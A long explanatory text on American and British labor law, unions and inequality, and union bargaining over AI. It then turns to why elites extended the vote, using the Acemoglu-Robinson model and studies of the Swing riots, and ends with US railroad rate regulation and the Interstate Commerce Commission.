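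The Norris-La Guardia Act of 1932 finally barred federal courts from issuing injunctions against most peaceful strikes and picketing. It also made "yellow-dog" contracts, in which workers promised not to join a union, unenforceable in federal court. In 1941 the Supreme Court relied on this Act to exempt most ordinary union activity from the Sherman Act. Like the British Act of 1906, the 1932 Act restrained the courts but did not require employers to bargain.

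### The Wagner Act

Congress imposed that requirement in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act after its sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner. The Act protects workers who organize, bargain or strike. It forbids employers to fire people for union activity or to set up unions that they control. Congress created the National Labor Relations Board to run union elections and hear complaints.

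To get an election, workers must show the Board that at least 30 percent of their colleagues, under current rules, are interested. Board officials decide which jobs belong together in a "bargaining unit" and hold a secret ballot. If most voters choose the union, it represents everyone in the unit, including people who voted against it. Elections gave workers a way to win recognition without first shutting down the business.

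The employer must then bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. Managers have to meet the union and consider its proposals, and they generally cannot change pay or conditions on their own until talks reach a deadlock. But they do not have to agree to anything. If they concede nothing, the union must find some way to apply pressure, usually a strike.

Many employers ignored the Act at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. Before the Court ruled, members of the United Auto Workers sat down inside General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, on December 30, 1936, and refused to leave. By occupying the plants, they prevented the company from bringing in replacements, and because some of these plants made essential car bodies, the strike crippled production elsewhere. A judge ordered the strikers out, but Governor Frank Murphy declined to use the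 National Guard to evict them. After 44 days, General Motors recognized the union.

In April 1937 the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act by five votes to four in *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*. It reasoned that a strike in a large steel company would disrupt trade between states, which Congress had the power to regulate. Two years later, the Court ruled that employers could fire sit-down strikers, so workers lost the tactic that had won at Flint. But unions now had an enforceable right to recognition.

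Congress excluded farm laborers and domestic servants from the Wagner Act, as it did from Social Security, and has never extended the Act to them. Some states, including California in 1975, have passed bargaining laws for farmworkers.

### Taft-Hartley

After a huge wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946, Republicans won control of Congress, and in 1947 they passed the Taft-Hartley Act with the help of many southern Democrats. President Harry Truman vetoed it, but Congress overrode him. The Act kept the right to organize but added many limits on unions.

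The Taft-Hartley Act banned the closed shop, in which an employer agrees to hire only union members. It also let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that require workers to pay union fees, and about half the states now have one. The act removed the Wagner Act's protection from supervisors and independent contractors. It also outlawed most secondary boycotts, in which workers pressure one company by refusing to deal with another that does business with it. Railway workers had used this tactic in 1894.

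The Act brought back injunctions and damages for certain disputes. Employers could sue over unlawful boycotts, and a president could ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days if it threatened national health or safety. Within twelve years, Congress had given workers more power over their employers than ever before and then taken some of it away.

### Did unions reduce inequality?

Over the past century, American income inequality was low when union membership was high, and vice versa. Researchers long struggled to test whether unions caused this, because the government's main household survey did not ask about membership until 1973, when unions were already shrinking. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) filled the gap by combining more than 500 opinion polls from 1936 to 1986, mostly by Gallup, that recorded whether anyone in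 the household belonged to a union. The polls contain about 980,000 responses in total.

Households with a union member had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than otherwise similar households. This union premium stayed roughly constant for eight decades, while membership rose and fell. It was larger for people with less schooling and, for most of the period, for nonwhite households. These groups were also more likely to belong to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, so the premium went disproportionately to people who would otherwise have earned little.

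Farber and colleagues then estimated how much of the change in household inequality unions explain. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if a single household has all the income.

| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–1968 | Share of the rise in inequality, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing union and nonunion households | 24% | 10% |
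| Comparing national trends over time | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing changes across states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The household comparison assumes that unions affect only their own members, so it misses raises that nonunion employers might give to keep unions out and any laws that unions help to pass. The national comparison can include these effects, but it can also include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Farber and colleagues treat the national estimates as an upper bound.

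Stronger evidence of cause and effect comes from two federal policies that increased union membership much more in some states than in others. One was the Wagner Act, and the other was the government's support for unions at companies with military contracts during the Second World War, when new workers at those companies joined the union by default. Inequality fell more in the states that these policies affected most. A rise of 10 percentage points in membership reduced the share of income going to the top tenth by about 6 points. Military production during the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions in this way, had no such effect.

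The estimates rest on fewer than 50 states in an exceptional period, and the Wagner Act evidence alone is compatible with no effect on top incomes. Farber and colleagues urge extreme caution in applying the results to other times. Some studies of workplaces where unions narrowly won or lost an election have also found little effect on wages, although a union that wins narrowly may be weak.

States that gained many union members after 1935 had already had more strikes than other states since at least 1914, but most of those strikes had failed. Workers there had wanted unions for decades, but membership grew only in the ten years or so when the federal government took their side. Even then, polls show that the share of households with a union member had almost no net growth from 1937 to 1940, partly because of a recession, and then doubled during the war. A legal right to organize was not enough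 on its own, and unions grew fastest when the government also needed uninterrupted production.

### Why membership fell

By 2025 union membership in the American private sector had fallen from its postwar level of about a third to 5.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Counting government employees, 32.9 percent of whom were members, the rate was 10.0 percent, or 14.7 million people. It was 20.1 percent in 1983. (The 2025 figures leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.)

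Unions declined partly because jobs moved. Manufacturing workers made up nearly half of all union members in the 1950s and make up less than a tenth today. New workplaces begin without a union, so membership shrinks unless unions keep organizing. Employers also resisted unions more aggressively. A 1938 Supreme Court ruling allowed employers to replace strikers permanently, and many more threatened to after 1981, when President Ronald Reagan fired over 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Strikes by at least 1,000 workers fell from hundreds a year in the 1970s to fewer than 50 in most years since 1990.

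Baker blames Taft-Hartley above all, but the evidence that its right-to-work provision reduced union membership is weak. In an earlier version of their study, Farber and colleagues tested whether right-to-work laws had this effect and found no sufficiently robust result. Baker's complaint about penalties is easier to support. The National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to reinstate a fired organizer with back pay, but it cannot impose a fine, and the organizing drive may have collapsed by the time the order arrives. Baker's comparison with Canada needs qualifying, because unions there still cover about three in ten employees overall but only about 15 percent in the private sector.

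Austria is a clearer case of coverage that held up. Its union membership fell from about two-thirds of employees in 1960 to about a quarter by 2019, but collective agreements still cover about 98 percent of employees. Unions there negotiate for whole industries rather than one workplace at a time, and nearly all private companies must belong to the chamber of commerce that signs the agreements for employers. A worker can therefore receive a negotiated wage without persuading colleagues to join a union. This arrangement protects pay well, but if employers or the government decide to abandon it, a union with fewer members may find it harder to strike.

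In *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, recommends industry-wide bargaining in the United States. It argues that high union membership has not always been enough to protect workers when technology changes.

### Bargaining over AI

Health care workers negotiated one of the most detailed American agreements on AI. On August 22, 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital operator, settled the text with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. Their *AI and Technology* (2025) commits both sides to "timely communication" about new technology that affects people's jobs. It also creates a national task force of five union and five management representatives, and encourages Kaiser's more than 3,500 workplace teams to propose uses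 for AI.

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the unions and management disagreed about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from the start, when managers first define a problem and consider possible tools. Management raised concerns about confidentiality and pointed out that many parts of the organization make technology decisions. The agreement left the task force to work out a process for early involvement. The task force can review plans, raise concerns and make recommendations, but none of its listed functions lets workers block a system. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks and so was not a detached observer.

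The goodwill over AI did not prevent conflict over pay. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that employees had ratified their contracts after two work stoppages, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii.

Film and television actors had more leverage, because studios remembered the strikes of 2023. On June 4, 2026, members of their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a contract without striking. The union's leaders say it protects actors against synthetic performers made with AI. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that over 90 percent of voters approved the deal, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios had asked for the longer term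 to gain stability, and the union agreed only after they made it worthwhile. The actors could bargain with the promise of an extra year without a strike because the studios still needed them.

A few contracts restrict layoffs directly. A 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University, quoted in a guide by the AFT (2026), a national teachers' union, bars the university from laying off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI. This is stronger than a promise to consult, but the quoted rule concerns layoffs and reduced appointments, so the university could presumably leave posts empty when people retire. The union might also have to prove that AI directly caused a layoff. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pennsylvania also won AI safeguards in a new contract, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*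 (2026) reported in November.

Other unions have met more resistance. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes two large unions that brought AI clauses to contract talks, and an arbitration ruling that showed how employers opposed them. *What We're Reading*, a September 2026 post by Phillips for the Labor Heritage Foundation, relays a case from the Tacoma News Tribune in Washington State. Workers there learned about an AI tool only after the paper's owner, McClatchy, was already using it, when a reporter discovered that the company had used it to rewrite a colleague's article and had published the result without the colleague's byline. The reporter's union, the NewsGuild, made AI policy a central demand in its contract campaign.

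The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) treats such contracts as evidence that bargaining works and calls for stronger labor law. The institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, supports the PRO Act, a bill that would override state right-to-work laws and fine employers who break the Wagner Act. The House of Representatives passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on either.

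Existing union contracts also cover few of the office workers whose tasks language models can do. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 1.3 percent of workers in professional and technical services belonged to unions, along with 1.2 percent in insurance and 0.8 percent in finance. An essay in The New Republic argues that AI may eliminate such jobs before the people who hold them come to see themselves as a group with common interests. The Wagner Act already gives most of these workers the right to form a union, but they would have to organize while they still have jobs.

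## Why did ruling groups extend the vote?

The parliaments that protected pickets in 1875 and reversed the Taff Vale judgment in 1906 answered partly to working men. Landowners had dominated the earlier parliaments that gave those men the vote, and many members had expected poorer voters to tax the rich. If the members extended the vote out of fear, a ruling group with less to fear might not do the same. But if they acted from conviction or for party advantage, ordinary people's power depends less on being able to threaten their rulers.

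### The British reforms

Before 1832, property and local custom determined who held the franchise, the legal right to vote, in Britain. Manchester had no members of Parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, still elected two. Five reforms between 1832 and 1928 replaced this system with equal votes for nearly all adults. The political scientist Robert Dahl gives the share of people aged 20 and over who could vote at each stage in *On Democracy* (1998).

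| Reform | Main groups who gained the vote | Share of adults before | Share of adults after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class householders | 4% | 7% |
| 1867 | Working men in towns | 9% | 16% |
| 1884 | Working men in the countryside | 18% | 29% |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men, most women over 30 | 30% | 74% |
| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | 74% | 97% |

The early figures are uncertain. According to the Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, the 1832 Act increased the electorate of England and Wales from about 366,000 to 650,000, or 18 percent of men. For the whole United Kingdom, Spychal's *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (2026) puts the share at no more than 16.6 percent of men in 1847, and probably nearer 15 percent, because some men were registered in several places. The share also varied widely by place. In towns, a man generally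 qualified if his home was worth £10 a year in rent, which gave the vote to 25 percent of men in the London borough of Lambeth but only 9 percent in Stoke, where rents were lower.

Later reforms were larger. The 1867 Act added some 938,000 voters to an electorate of about a million, according to *Reform Acts*, and the 1884 Act added about 2 million to an electorate of 3 million. LSE's *History of General Elections* points out that about 40 percent of men and all women still had no vote in 1885. In 1918 the electorate grew from 8.4 million to about 21.4 million, according to the historian Kevin Jefferys.

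Many early voters could not vote freely. They voted in public until 1872, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted and evict those who displeased him.

### A promise that nobody believes

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites gave the poor the vote to prevent revolution. Handouts would let an elite keep its power, but the poor would expect them to end once the danger passed. This is a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise of future benefits because whoever makes it could later withdraw them freely. The vote solves the problem because poor voters can then set taxes themselves.

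Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. In each period, everyone first learns whether a revolution is possible. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, dividing the revenue equally among everyone. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth.

The outcome depends largely on two numbers. The first, μ, is the share of wealth that would survive a revolution for the poor to divide among themselves. The second, q, is the chance that a revolution is possible in any given period. In other periods, a revolution would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one.

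Acemoglu and Robinson's main result, Proposition 1, applies when the poor prefer revolt to a single handout, but prefer democracy to revolt. In that case, the elite responds to a threat by extending the vote if q is below a certain threshold, and with handouts that last only as long as the threat if q is above it.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor are more likely to win the vote when they rarely threaten the elite. If threats are frequent, the poor can rely on the elite having to pay them again soon. If threats are rare, the next payment may be many years away, so the poor demand the vote instead of settling for money. The two economists use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced Bismarck's insurance without giving workers control of the government.

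### A worked example

Suppose 80 percent of people are poor. Each poor person owns wealth of 1 and each rich person owns 16, so the average is 4. Each unit of wealth earns 1 a year in ordinary production (A = 1), but only 0.7 in untaxable home production (B = 0.7). If the tax rate exceeded 30 percent, owners would move all their wealth into home production, so 30 percent is the highest workable rate. People value next year's income at 0.9 times the same income now, so a steady income of 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

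A poor person can compare three futures:

- Under the status quo, the person earns 1 a year, worth 10 in total.
- In a democracy, poor voters choose the 30 percent tax. The person keeps 0.7 and receives 30 percent of the average income of 4, which is 1.2. That makes 1.9 a year, worth 19.
- After a revolution, the poor divide what survives. Each gets 4μ/0.8, or 5μ, a year, worth 50μ.

If μ is 0.3, revolution is worth 15. The poor would choose it over the status quo, but not over democracy.

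Handouts are worth more to the poor than the status quo but less than democracy. At the highest tax, a handout leaves a poor person 0.9 better off this year. The same gain in every later year would be worth another 8.1, but the elite give handouts only in years with a threat, and each later year has a probability q of bringing one. The best handouts the elite can offer are therefore worth 10 + 0.9 + 8.1q, where 10 is the value of the status quo.

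| Chance of a threat (q) | Wealth that survives (μ) | Value of revolution | Value of best handouts | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 15 | 12.5 | Extends the vote |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 | 16.6 | Pays handouts |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 11 | 12.5 | Pays handouts |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 10 or less | 12.5 | Nothing |

With μ at 0.3, the threshold value of q is about 0.51. A rich person's prospects are worth 160 under the status quo, 124 in a democracy and nothing after a revolution. The elite therefore extends the vote only when handouts would fail to prevent a revolution. If μ were above 0.38, even democracy would not prevent one.

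The last two rows show how much the elite's offer depends on μ. When revolt would ruin the people who attempt it, the elite can offer less or nothing, so anything that makes revolt less rewarding, possibly including AI, weakens the elite's reason to share power.

### How well the history fits

Acemoglu and Robinson find plenty of evidence that ruling groups extended the vote because they feared unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, opposed votes for all men and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed giving better-off workers the vote, but the House of Commons, by then calmer, saw no need for it. Reform came in 1867, after an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park. Sweden's Conservatives dropped their opposition to reform in November 1918, as revolution spread through Germany and workers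 protested at home.

The simple model fits the 1832 Act badly, though. In the model, giving the vote to a minority achieves nothing, because only a poor majority can guarantee higher taxes on the rich. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and the Parliament they elected cut poor relief. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that explaining gradual reform requires adding a middle class to the model, between the rich and the poor.

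They also assume that the poor act together. In their model, anyone who stays at home during the revolution can be left out when the winners divide the wealth, so nobody gains by letting others take the risk. Real rioters had no such guarantee and risked being hanged.

### The Swing riots

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, which took away much of their winter work. Rioters also burned haystacks and demanded money, and letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented leader like Ned Ludd, threatened farmers and landowners. By early 1831 the riots had spread across much of southern and eastern England. That spring and summer, voters elected a new House of Commons in what was almost a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

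*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses this timing to test the theory. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Between the 1830 and 1831 elections, the reformers (Whigs and their Radical allies) increased their share of English seats from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. After adjusting for earlier Whig support and local conditions, Aidt and Franck found that each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share by about 0.47 percentage points. By this estimate, the riots account for about 5 of the 14 points the reformers gained.

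Riots might have been more common where people already wanted reform. To account for this, Aidt and Franck used the riots' spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, in Kent. They predicted the number of riots in each constituency from how many days it took to walk there from Sevenoaks. This method gave a much larger effect. The share of reformers elected was 28 percentage points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots than in the quarter with the fewest.

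The method works only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the vote only through the riots. Nobody can prove that. Sevenoaks is near London, so distance from it could also reflect a constituency's links with the capital, though Aidt and Franck adjusted for those links. Their other checks support the result. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict how it voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect in 1831.

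The laborers gained little. The Whig government sent troops against them, and courts had 19 people hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia. Farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites extend the vote to the people who threaten them, but the 1832 reform extended it to others. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor.

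### The one-vote majority

Before that election, on March 22, 1831, the House of Commons had approved the reform bill in principle by only one vote, 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the 466 English members who voted and reached a rather different conclusion about their motives.

Aidt and Franck compared members' votes on the bill with protests in the members' home counties and petitions from their constituencies. Riots in the countryside had no measurable effect. Violence in towns appeared to matter at first, but its effect became statistically insignificant once they also accounted for petitions and peaceful meetings in favor of reform, which continued to matter. An extra 10,000 people at reform meetings in a member's county raised the chance of a vote for the bill by about 2.5 percentage points.

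Self-interest mattered too. The bill gave the counties more seats, and many of the new county voters were tenants whom landlords could influence. After adjusting for party, county members were 27 percentage points more likely than others to support the bill. The vote was so close that any of these influences could have decided the result.

The two studies are compatible. Many members spent much of the winter in London, while most voters lived in or near small market towns surrounded by farmland, and a burning haystack alarmed neighbors more than people who read about it in the newspaper. The House of Lords rejected the bill later in 1831 and gave way in 1832 only after more unrest, when the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it.

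Fear of revolution seems to have mattered in other countries too. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that a revolution somewhere in Europe between 1820 and 1938 was associated with 75 percent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighboring countries. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark offered a constitution days after fighting in Vienna and Berlin. The economist Roger Congleton objects that governments usually passed reforms under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. His second objection is more serious, because a theory that counts successful protests and ignores failed ones overstates the effect of protest. But orderly legislation doesn't rule out fear, because a threat can lead to reform without an uprising.

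### Other reasons to extend the vote

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain why elites might extend the vote even when nothing threatens them. When few people can vote, politicians can win by promising jobs and favors to just over half of them. The other voters help pay for these favors and receive none. As the number of voters grows, the same money provides less for each of them, and politicians do better by offering public goods such as clean water and sewers. Most of the elite may prefer this change, particularly if they live in crowded cities where disease spreads.

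The theory fits the later nineteenth century better than the years just after 1832, because Parliament did not require every local authority to provide sewers until 1875. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta studied English and Welsh towns and found that widening the local vote at first reduced spending on such services. Many of the new voters were middle-class taxpayers who did not want higher bills. Spending increased only where the vote spread further.

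The political scientists Gary Cox, Adriane Fresh and Sebastian Saiegh agree that unrest worried the elite in 1832, but they think the elite wanted better protection against unrest. Property owners needed stronger police forces but feared what ministers might do with them. The Reform Act abolished many small boroughs through which governments and patrons controlled seats, which made it easier for the Commons to hold ministers to account. Parliament could then support stronger policing with less risk. London already had a new police force in 1829, but in 1835 Parliament required chartered towns to create forces, and in 1839 it allowed counties to do so. If this account is right, the bargain that widened the vote also made later revolts harder, which in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms means a lower μ.

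Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 is the strongest example for the view that party competition extended the vote. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the House of Commons, helped defeat a Liberal bill in 1866 that would have added about 400,000 voters, then passed the 1867 Act, which added more than twice as many. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb saw this as an attempt to win the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs and only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and that the Conservatives lost the next election. They think both parties had accepted that reform was coming and were competing over its terms.

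Public pressure made some reform likely and may explain why Disraeli acted, but bargaining in Parliament decided how many people gained the vote. The Conservative government, under the Earl of Derby, had no majority in the Commons, so Disraeli needed Liberal votes and accepted one amendment after another that made his bill more generous.

Some reformers were also sincere. Aidt and Franck note that leading Whigs had wanted to enfranchise respectable property owners long before the Swing riots, partly from principle and partly because they expected such voters to support them. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that changing values led countries to give the poor the vote, because educated Europeans had known the arguments for equality since the eighteenth century, yet countries acted on them decades apart. But ideas could still determine whether a government afraid of unrest extended the vote or relied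 on soldiers.

### Votes for women

The threat of revolution explains women's suffrage poorly. British suffragettes smashed windows and set fire to buildings, but they could not have overthrown the state. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this and attribute the change mostly to new attitudes toward women. They add that women's votes had no major effect on redistribution between rich and poor, so the elite had less reason to resist.

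Attitudes alone cannot explain the delay in giving British women the vote. According to *Reform Acts*, most members of Parliament supported women's suffrage in principle by 1897, but no woman could vote in a national election until 1918. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians gave women the vote when they expected to gain from it and when a broad suffrage movement pressed them. Many British Liberals feared that giving women the vote under the existing property rules would mainly add wealthy Conservative voters. In 1912 the largest suffragist organization allied with the Labour Party, which supported votes for working-class women too. The organization also campaigned against Liberals who had opposed women's suffrage.

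The First World War then gave opponents of women's suffrage a dignified way to back down. Parliament had to rewrite the voting rules anyway, because many soldiers had lost their right to vote by moving away from home. In 1918 it extended the vote to women, but only to those over 30 who met a property test themselves or through their husbands, partly so that women would not outnumber men among voters. UK Parliament's *Influence and indifference* dates equal voting rights to 1928.

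French women did not get the vote until 1944, even though France had a strong republican tradition. Many politicians on the left feared that Catholic women would vote for the right. Teele's account fits this delay better than one based on attitudes.

Women's votes also changed what governments did, which benefited other people as well as women. The economist Grant Miller found that when American states gave women the vote, local spending on public health rose and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent.

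### Did the vote reduce inequality?

Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that wider voting caused the fall in inequality in several countries. They cite the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson's estimates of the Gini coefficient for England and Wales, which were 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901. In these estimates, inequality peaked soon after the 1867 reform.

The figures are weak. Charles Feinstein, who built the wage index behind Engels' pause, examined Williamson's sources in 1988 and found no good evidence of such a steep rise and fall. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that nineteenth-century income data are not very reliable and that not everyone accepts this pattern.

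The timing of taxation also fits the model poorly. In the model, poor voters immediately choose the highest workable tax. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national output in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but the First World War came in between, and social spending remained low until well into the twentieth century. The theory that fear of revolution widened the vote could still be right even if the vote did little to reduce inequality before 1900.

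### When rulers took the vote back

The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. If it could, extending the vote would be no more believable than promising handouts. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that once people can vote and have formed parties, it becomes relatively hard to exclude them.

PoliSciData's *Britain's 1832 Reform Act Amplified or Silenced Local Political Activism* summarizes research by Aidt and Gabriel Leon-Ablan, who found that places that gained seats in 1832 sent more petitions to Parliament afterward, partly because local groups became better organized. Places that lost seats sent fewer. One reform can therefore help people demand further reform, but losing representation can weaken their ability to protest.

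France had already shown that a legislature could reverse a reform. It gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 the legislature took it away from 2.8 million of them.

The loss lasted much longer in the American South. After the Civil War, Congress required the defeated southern states to let Black men vote, and federal troops helped protect them. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. About 2,000 Black men held public office during this period, known as Reconstruction, and the Republican Party, which most Black voters supported, governed much of the region for a time.

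White Democrats first used murder, intimidation and fraud to win back the state governments. In 1877, the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Republican state governments. From 1890, southern states changed their constitutions to exclude Black voters without mentioning race. They imposed poll taxes, which people had to pay before voting, and literacy tests that white officials could apply as they liked. Louisiana exempted men from its tests if their fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, when almost no Black man in the state could.

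Black voter registration collapsed in several Southern states. In Mississippi, about 67 percent of Black men of voting age were registered in 1867, but fewer than 6 percent were in 1892. Louisiana had 130,334 Black voters on its rolls in 1896 and 5,320 in 1900. Alabama had more than 180,000 Black men of voting age in 1900, but only about 3,000 could register under its new constitution of 1901. Many poor white men also lost the vote because they could not pay the poll tax.

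National institutions did little to stop Southern states from disenfranchising Black men. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate never approved it. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules in 1898. In 1903 it refused to help Black men in Alabama, suggesting that they seek relief from the political system that had excluded them.

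Southern landowners still needed Black workers to grow cotton, but this dependence did not protect those workers' right to vote. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work or can leave, and landowners used debt, vagrancy laws and violence to prevent both. The right had also depended on federal force from the start. When the federal government withdrew that force, white elites could break the commitment to Black suffrage with few consequences.

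Most Black southerners could not vote again until 75 years after Mississippi adopted its new constitution, when a mass movement persuaded Congress to pass the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act suspended literacy tests in much of the South and let federal officials register voters when local ones refused. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent by 1967.

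## Did railroad regulation bring a new monopoly under public control?

White men in the American Midwest could vote long before railroads reached their farms. When many of them turned against the railroads in the 1870s, they still needed a way to use their votes against companies that operated across many states and could afford years of lawsuits. More than thirty years passed before a federal agency could set a railroad's rates.

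### Why a short trip could cost more than a long one

A railroad must pay for its track, stations and debts however few trains it runs, but carrying one more carload costs it little. Where several railroads connected the same two cities, each would rather carry freight at low rates than run empty cars, so rates fell until they contributed little to the cost of the track. Most country stations had only one line. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* says that railroads competed for long hauls but not for short ones.

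Suppose a line runs 600 miles from a river city to a port and passes a farm town 400 miles from the port. Each year it carries 8,000 carloads from the city and 2,000 from the town, and its fixed costs are $100,000. An extra carload costs $20 to carry from the city and $15 from the town. Rival lines keep the city rate down to $25, so each city carload contributes $5 to fixed costs, for a total of $40,000. The railroad collects the other $60,000 from the town by charging $30 a carload on top of the $15. A farmer therefore pays $45 to send a carload of wheat 400 miles, while a city merchant pays $25 to send one 600 miles.

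| Situation | City rate | Town rate | Contribution to fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals compete for city freight | $25 | $45 | $100,000 |
| A law caps the town rate at the city rate | $25 | $25 | $60,000 |
| Rivals all agree to charge more | $29 | $29 | $100,000 |

Under the cap alone, the railroad loses $40,000 a year. It can break even at a single rate of $29, but only if its rivals charge the same. Railroads tried to arrange this through pools, which fixed rates and divided the traffic or revenue. Pools often collapsed because each member could gain by secretly undercutting the others and courts would not enforce the agreements.

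A single rate would save the farmer $16 and cost the merchant $4, so the railroads' customers did not all want the same law. The farmer also benefits from the cheap city freight, because without it the town would have to cover all the fixed costs and its rate would rise to $65.

### The Granger laws and the courts

Farmers organized through the Grange, a society founded in 1867 to educate rural families and relieve their isolation. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which set maximum rates or created commissions to do so. The historian George Miller argued that merchants in towns with unfavorable rates did more than the Grange to get these laws passed.

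Railroads ignored some of the laws and challenged others in court. After the financial panic of 1873, they also blamed regulation for the lack of new investment. Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had all repealed their strictest rules by 1878. The National Archives describes state regulation as "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt".

The states won the main legal argument. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the owners of a Chicago grain warehouse challenged a state limit on storage charges. The Supreme Court upheld the limit by seven votes to two, reasoning that owners who use their property in ways that affect the public must accept public control. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that anyone who thought a legislature had abused this power should "resort to the polls, not to the courts". The Court applied the same rule to railroads on the same day.

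The Supreme Court then barred states from regulating most long-distance rail traffic. The Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry freight to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois prosecuted the company under its law against charging more for a shorter haul. In the *Wabash* decision of October 1886, the Court ruled that only Congress could regulate a journey that crossed state lines.

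### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The Interstate Commerce Act, which became law in February 1887, required "reasonable and just" rates and banned pools and the rebates that railroads gave to large customers. It also banned charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice before raising them.

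The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The president appointed its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three could belong to one party, and none could own railroad stock. The ICC could demand company records and question witnesses, but it could not enforce its own orders. When a railroad refused to obey, the ICC had to sue in federal court, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*.

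In 1897 the Supreme Court took away most of the power the ICC thought it had. In May it ruled that the commission could declare an existing rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. A railroad that lost a case could therefore lower its rate by a token amount and wait for the next complaint. In November the Court considered railroads that charged more to carry goods to Troy, Alabama, than through Troy to Montgomery. It held that competition at Montgomery could justify the higher rate to Troy, and this reasoning excused the practice almost everywhere it occurred. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the decision went far to make the ICC "a useless body, for all practical purposes".

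Congress restored the commission's power in stages. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set a maximum rate after a complaint. The commission's orders took effect unless a railroad persuaded a court to stop them, and a railroad that disobeyed faced a fine of $5,000 a day. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 removed the words about similar circumstances and let the ICC suspend a rate increase until the railroad justified it. In 1911 the commission used this power to refuse large increases that railroads in the East and West had requested.

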